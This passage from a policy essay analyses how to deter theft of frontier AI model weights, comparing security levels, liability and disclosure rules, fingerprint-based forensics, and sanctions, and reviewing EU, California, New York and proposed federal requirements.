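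Without confirmed weight thefts to study, no one can estimate how many customers a developer would lose after a theft or how much it would lose in court. Researchers could still study how better forensics affects prevention before a theft occurs, by comparing how security spending changes at developers that give fingerprints to an independent laboratory and at those that don't. The results would be rough because there are so few developers, and those that volunteered might already be more careful. They would still be better evidence than comparisons with cars and uranium.

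### Liability and disclosure rules

A government could strengthen the accountability effect through strict liability, which would make a developer pay a penalty whenever its weights are stolen, however careful it had been. In the worked example with forensics, a penalty of just over $50 million per theft would be enough for the developer to buy the measure.

A negligence rule could achieve the same with a smaller penalty. Suppose the developer pays the penalty only if thieves succeed and it had not bought the measure. Its expected cost is then 0.2 × ($200 million + the penalty) without the measure, and $46 million with it ($16 million in expected losses plus $30 million for the measure). A penalty of just over $30 million is enough, because buying the measure removes all risk of a penalty.

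Both figures assume that investigators trace every theft. If, as assumed earlier for illustration, half of stolen models surface and a test matches 90 per cent of those, investigators trace only 45 per cent of thefts. The penalty would then have to exceed $67 million under negligence and $111 million under strict liability. Better forensics reduces the penalty required, provided that the developer can't hide the evidence.

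In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the best basis for private lawsuits over AI, but warns that any threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is especially worrying because society relies on developers to discover many of those risks. He calls liability after the fact "in certain respects perverse" when used alone, and wants government or independent experts to check developers' precautions in advance.

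For weights, a developer might be tempted to stop looking for stolen copies, or to keep fewer logs that could show how they were stolen. A negligence rule reduces this temptation for a company that has met the required standard, because it would not be penalized for the theft. A careless company would still want to hide a theft, so the government could impose a separate and larger penalty for concealment and promise leniency to developers that report promptly. A prompt report can also help other companies fix the same vulnerability before thieves use it against them.

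Someone also has to establish whether the developer was careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which lists theft and misuse among the risks of developing an AI system, argues that secrecy in frontier development makes responsibility hard to assign. Drawing on practice in fields such as nuclear energy and cybersecurity, it proposes that developers document their safety work in detail. For a leak, useful records would include who could copy the weights and which protections were running at the time. A court could then compare the developer's precautions with the standard without relying on the account the company gives after the theft.

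Liability is less useful when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. An article in Lawfare points out that a company has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that limit, because the victims will bear them. It adds that competition to release the most advanced model encourages companies to underinvest in safety. Raising the penalty from $10 billion to $100 billion would not further deter a company that would go bankrupt at $5 billion. Compulsory insurance could make more money available for victims, but it could also bring back moral hazard unless the insurer charged careless developers more.

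The government could avoid some of these problems by requiring the security measure. In the worked example, the developer would then have to keep it even after forensics had halved the number of attempts. The developer's expected cost would be $46 million, only $6 million more than if it dropped the measure, and the chance of theft would be 0.08 instead of 0.20. In Tsoy's analysis of ordinary errors, minimum standards also increase investment in safety. But strict standards reduce profits in his model, and may slow the adoption of AI or drive a developer out of the market. For the most expensive security levels, a government would have to weigh these effects against harm that the developer does not count among its own costs.

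## How to divide effort between prevention and forensics

Officials who want fewer thefts can require stronger security, pay for it, or make punishment more likely. How far punishment can replace security depends on the thief, and putting numbers into the inequality from the first section gives a rough answer.

### The inequality with numbers

A thief attempts a theft if *p*(*B* − *aF*) > *c*. Suppose the weights are worth *B* = 1,000 to the thief (the units could be millions of dollars), an attempt costs *c* = 50 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.4), and nobody punishes thieves (*aF* = 0). The expected gain is 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, eight times the cost, so the thief makes the attempt.

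Denial alone deters this thief once *p* falls to 0.05, where the expected gain equals the cost. Adding an expected penalty, *aF*, of 40, such as a 4 per cent chance of a penalty of 1,000, reduces the value of a successful theft to 960. The developer then has to get *p* down to 50 ÷ 960, or about 0.052, which is hardly easier than reaching 0.05. If *p* stays at 0.4, the expected penalty has to reach 875, because 0.4 × (1,000 − 875) = 50. With the 8 per cent overall chance of punishment from the earlier four-step example, the penalty itself would have to be nearly 11 times the value of the weights.

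| Expected penalty (*aF*) | Chance of success at which theft stops paying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 |
| 40 | 0.052 |
| 250 | 0.067 |
| 500 | 0.10 |
| 750 | 0.20 |
| 875 | 0.40 |

The first 500 of expected penalty raises the tolerable chance of success by only 5 percentage points, while the next 375 raises it by 30. Punishment can therefore replace a lot of security only when it is already likely and severe.

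The table understates the value of denial, because good security usually raises *c* as well as lowering *p*. If an attempt cost 100 instead of 50, a *p* of 0.10 would be enough to deter the thief without any penalty. Cutting *p* from 0.4 to 0.1 also prevents three-quarters of successful thefts even by a thief who keeps trying just as often. An expected penalty of 500, with *p* still at 0.4, would not change that thief's behaviour.

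An expected penalty of 500 would deter other thieves, though. Without it, an attempt is worthwhile only for someone who values the weights at more than 125. The penalty raises that cut-off to 625, which deters everyone in between. Moderate penalties work on people who value the weights only moderately, which probably excludes the governments that developers worry about most.

The balance shifts towards detection when the thief gains only by selling the model openly. A spy keeps the full value of the weights after exposure, but a company may lose its customers. If exposure destroys a share *s* of the value, theft pays only if

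*p*(*B* − *a*(*F* + *sB*)) > *c*

If the thief faces a 50 per cent chance of exposure and punishment, deterring the spy takes a penalty of 1,750. For a company that would lose every sale, a penalty of 750 is enough, because the lost sales count for another 1,000. If only some countries would shut the product out, and they account for 40 per cent of its value, the penalty needed is 1,350.

The speed of detection also matters, because models become outdated within months. A company that sells a stolen model for a year before anyone proves the match has already earned most of what it could. In that case *s* is close to zero, and the company is nearly as hard to deter as the spy.

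### Four thefts

Suppose a criminal group steals the weights, fails to collect a ransom and posts them online. The developer can identify an unaltered copy by comparing it directly with the original, without statistical tests. If the group sends a sample to back up its threat before publication, the developer can use the same comparison to check whether it is bluffing. After publication, lineage tests can find renamed descendants on download sites, and the sites can remove them. But nobody can recall the copies on private drives, and the group may live where no court will convict it. Almost all the useful effort against this threat is therefore prevention, and the obvious target is SL3, the level that RAND matched to crime syndicates.

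A state that runs the weights in secret is even harder to punish. At the 0.8 per cent chance of punishment in the earlier example, the penalty would have to exceed 100 times the value of the weights. SL4 has a better chance of deterring the state, partly because it raises *c*. If routine operations stop working and the state has to mount one that costs 500, the attempt is no longer worthwhile at a *p* of 0.5. A lineage test can't be run on a model that is kept secret, but access logs are still valuable. A government that learns of the theft can run the same model against its own networks and fix the flaws it finds before the thief exploits them. It can also plan for a rival that has the model.

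Forensics is most useful against a foreign company that sells a fine-tuned version, because the company has to put the model where customers, and therefore testers, can reach it. If an independent laboratory confirms a match, cloud providers and customers have a reason to drop the product even before any government acts, and officials have firmer grounds for sanctions. Prevention still matters because the company may have got the weights from a state service, and SL3 isn't meant to stop state services. The company can also avoid the test by keeping the stolen model private, distilling it and selling the student, which leaves much weaker evidence.

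An insider who sells the weights to a rival has to go through the developer's own systems, so the same controls can help both prevent and detect the theft. Requiring two people to approve any copy makes the theft harder and creates a record of who asked. At the 32 per cent chance of punishment in the earlier example, the penalty has to be only about 2.7 times what the thief gains, which for an employee is the sale price, not the value of the model. Peter Williams sold eight stolen exploits for $1.3 million, so by the same ratio a penalty equivalent to $3.6 million should have deterred him. A seven-year sentence plausibly costs a well-paid professional that much, but he sold them anyway, perhaps because he expected not to be caught.

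The developer can also sue the buyer if they operate in the same country. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an American developer sue a rival that knowingly uses its stolen secrets. During the suit, a court can order the rival to hand over its model's weights, which allows the most reliable lineage tests. If the developer wins, the court can award damages and forbid the rival from using the model. The developer has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, so it can lose the case if its security was weak.

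### Whether protection against states is worth the price

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to make the top security level achievable. Nevo argues that the market will not do this unaided, because a developer bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign government plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit during a war, for instance, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer. A developer that invests heavily in security also falls behind competitors that do not.

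Nevo calls the aim "optionality". The government would develop the tools for SL5 now, and developers or agencies would use them only if a model became important enough. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would work on rewriting insecure software, and other agencies would release protections against hardware tampering that they have so far kept to themselves. The National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using real zero-days and employees' credentials.

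After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would fund small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train them. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that turned out, after training, to be dangerous if stolen. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them jointly with companies, much as it does the national laboratories.

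The best argument for this is lead time. A government can impose sanctions within weeks of deciding to, but a secure data centre takes years to build, and in 2024 RAND was urging developers to start investing at once. However, the pilot sites don't protect a model's weights during the months they are on the training cluster, before anyone could move them to a shelter, and a thief might steal them during that time.

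Sceptics, whom Brundage calls "security doomers", doubt that these security measures are worthwhile, and he sets out their case before answering it. They argue that attackers need to succeed only once, and that the strongest states will spend heavily to get in, given that the Stuxnet operation against Iran reportedly cost around $1 billion. They also argue that strict measures could destroy the lead they are supposed to protect. A developer could not survive in the market if it slowed its research by half or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor, and requiring security clearances would exclude many of the non-citizens on whom American developers depend.

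This objection can be strong. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its foreign rivals and tight security slows its research by a third. After 18 months the developer is certain to have lost its whole lead, to prevent a theft that might never have happened. That is a bad trade for someone who cares only about the lead. It looks better to someone who worries about criminals misusing the model, since falling behind doesn't give anyone the weights.

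Brundage replies that only the weights of the most capable models need the strictest measures. He points out that nuclear weapons are both well guarded and ready for use, and that companies protect the master keys behind internet encryption even though billions of people rely on them. The comparison with keys is slightly too favourable to his case, because a key is tiny and can stay inside one specialised device, while a large model has to run on many chips at once to serve its customers. His examples make it plausible that security and heavy use can coexist, but they provide little evidence of how much that would cost.

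He expects the price to fall if developers and governments share the work. He suggests public and philanthropic money for confidential computing, tax credits for chip companies that bring it to market sooner, and a government commitment to consider such features when awarding contracts. He also wants free, well-documented designs for internal systems that let researchers use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it.

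Nobody has published a measurement of how much any of these controls slows research, so both sides of the dispute are guessing. The sceptics are more persuasive about compartments that stop researchers from talking to one another than about a cap on outgoing data, which most researchers would never notice.

### Where sanctions fit

IAPS and Just Security would put more of the effort into punishment. They write about distillation, but much of their argument also applies to weight theft. IAPS reasons that the Chinese companies presumably knew they were breaking the developers' terms and went ahead because the expected penalty was trivial compared with the value of what they took.

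Just Security proposes raising the pressure in phases. The Commerce Department would first put the companies on the Entity List. The president would then use emergency economic powers to stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and to freeze the assets of the executives, engineers and account brokers involved. Freezing the companies' own assets would come last. Officials would attach conditions for relief to each step, because the purpose is to change the companies' behaviour.

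The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act fits stolen weights better than distilled answers, which a court might not accept as trade secrets. IAPS notes that the president must impose at least five of the act's 12 sanctions on anyone he identifies as an offender, and that he can also sanction people who gave the thief significant support. The act therefore fixes part of the penalty in advance, although the president still decides whom to identify.

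Sanctions also have drawbacks. Just Security warns that China could restrict exports of critical minerals, and that the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths itself. Some Chinese companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of an Entity List designation.

Nevo's main concern is intelligence services, which sanctions are least likely to deter. The two proposals therefore compete less than they first appear to.

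Prevention and forensics also cost very different amounts. The Congressional Budget Office's $35 million estimate for the House distillation bill covers identifying offenders over several years, and is less than half a per cent of the cost of even a $10 billion facility. Forensics and sanctions mostly use lawyers' time and diplomatic goodwill, so cutting them would free almost no money for prevention.

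### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect them adequately. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can show compliance by other means. The *Overview* also gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement begins.

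The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer that signs the code to set a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. State attackers are covered only if the developer expects them, but a frontier developer could hardly claim in late 2026 that it doesn't.

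The chapter then lists measures, any of which a developer may replace with something that achieves the same objective. The developer must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, set alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, encrypt the weights, and limit both the output of systems that can reach them and the number of people with direct access. It must also check the backgrounds of staff who could read or change the weights. Much of this resembles SL3. The chapter calls for confidential computing, which belongs to SL4, only "as appropriate". The developer explains its choices in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The chapter cites RAND's 2024 report as an example of relevant guidance.

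A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense for deterrence, because nobody would pay much to steal a model that is worse than a free one. The exemption also lets a developer stop paying to protect old models.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires AI developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, and then to do what they published. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company that promises little has few commitments to break. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, far below the $30 million or more that changed the developer's decision in the previous section's example.

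The rules on reporting a theft differ even more.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting stolen weights | Must someone have come to harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 5 days after the developer becomes aware | No |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | 72 hours | No |

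Under California's condition, a developer that found a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would have no duty to tell the state unless someone died or was hurt. The version of New York's law that the governor first signed counted any theft of weights as a reportable incident, according to the National Law Review. The final version has the same injury condition as California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the 72-hour reporting period starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain.

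The European wording is awkward in a different way, since it applies when the model's involvement "led to" a serious breach. But it lists weight exfiltration as an example, and it also covers breaches that the developer only suspects with reasonable likelihood. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

In July, two members of Congress proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would place heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report any unauthorised access to frontier weights. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a company that hid a theft for 100 days could owe up to $100 million, which is enough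 to affect its decisions.

Federal law already calls for minimum security standards for some models. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law, directs the Secretary of Defense to write security rules for the AI that the department buys, including its weights. The strictest rules must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The secretary must also weigh the cost of slowing AI development, which is the sceptics' concern. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the rules will become part of defence procurement regulations and the certification scheme for contractors. The rules won't apply to developers that don't sell to the department.

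California's law and the European code cover protecting weights and reporting incidents, but neither requires a developer to give anyone the means to recognise its model after a theft.

### Choosing among the tools

| Tool | Effect on the thief's calculation | Main drawback | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory security floor | Lowers *p*, raises *c* | Can slow research | Developers |
| Subsidies for research and pilot sites | Lower *p* and raise *c*, after several years | May fund work that companies would have done anyway | Taxpayers, with contributions from developers |
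| Reference fingerprints in escrow | Raise *a* | The collection is itself worth stealing | Developers |
| Independent testing bodies | Raise *a*; verify *p* | May depend on the companies they examine | Developers, through a levy |
| Breach disclosure | Raises *a*; helps other developers lower *p* | Can discourage developers from looking | Developers |
| Penalties set in advance | Raise *a* and *F* | Retaliation by other governments | Taxpayers |

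A mandatory minimum security level addresses Nevo's point about competition, since no developer would lose ground to a domestic rival by meeting it. Developers could still lose ground to foreign rivals, so the level matters. SL3 is a reasonable minimum for every frontier developer now. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly close to it, and it covers criminals and insiders, against whom prevention works best. SL4 should apply later, and only to models whose theft could seriously harm outsiders. Developers should pay for both, because otherwise the people a stolen model might hurt would be subsidising the company that failed to guard it. Customers will bear some of the cost through higher prices, which is fair.

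SL5 is different because its main benefit is to national security, and no customer will pay extra for it. Public money makes sense for confidential computing, secure designs that any developer can use, and a pilot site. Grants should require recipients to share what they learn, except for details that would help an attacker, so that the next developer doesn't have to pay to learn the same things.

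Fingerprints require the fewest resources of the measures listed. Hu and colleagues needed about 60 hours on one graphics processor to construct theirs for a public model. A frontier model's fingerprint would take more computation, but a negligible amount compared with training the model. The developer should deposit a fingerprint as soon as training ends, because a thief may strike before release. The laboratory should keep the collection of fingerprints offline, because someone who stole it could practise altering a stolen model until it no longer matched.

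An escrow would also improve breach disclosure. If the laboratory routinely tested new models and told the developer about a match, the developer would be aware of the breach, and the European five-day disclosure period would begin.

Verifying a security level requires people who can break into buildings and networks, while lineage testing requires statisticians, so two bodies might handle these jobs better than one. The security examiners need access to internal systems, which Anthropic says RAND's reviewers lacked. The FRONTIER Act would require the biggest developers to give licensed verifiers that access and to hire one of them for assessments at least every six months. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a federal watchdog would also report annually on whether the auditors remained independent of the AI industry. Even so, an examiner whose client can replace it has a reason to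 be lenient. Funding the examiners through a levy on all frontier developers and having a public agency assign them would remove most of that pressure.

California and New York should drop the injury condition from their disclosure requirements. The FRONTIER Act may be too broad, because "unauthorized access" could include an engineer who opened the wrong folder. A better trigger would be evidence that someone copied weights or seriously tried to. Reports should first go to the government in confidence, so that criminals don't learn about a weakness that is still open.

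Penalties set in advance need the least new law, but they depend on most of the other tools. A government that promises sanctions before it has an accepted way to prove a theft will have to either break its promise or act on claims from the accused company's competitors. It should also prepare for retaliation, for example by stockpiling, at taxpayers' expense, the minerals that China might withhold.

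Disclosure rules, fingerprint deposits and enforcement of SL3 can start within months. Research towards SL4 and SL5 should start at the same time, because it takes longest. Testing bodies come next, since they need staff and a record of accurate results before anyone will trust them in a dispute. Once they have that record, governments can announce what proof will trigger which sanctions. Full-scale SL5 facilities should wait until a pilot site has shown how much the security slows work.
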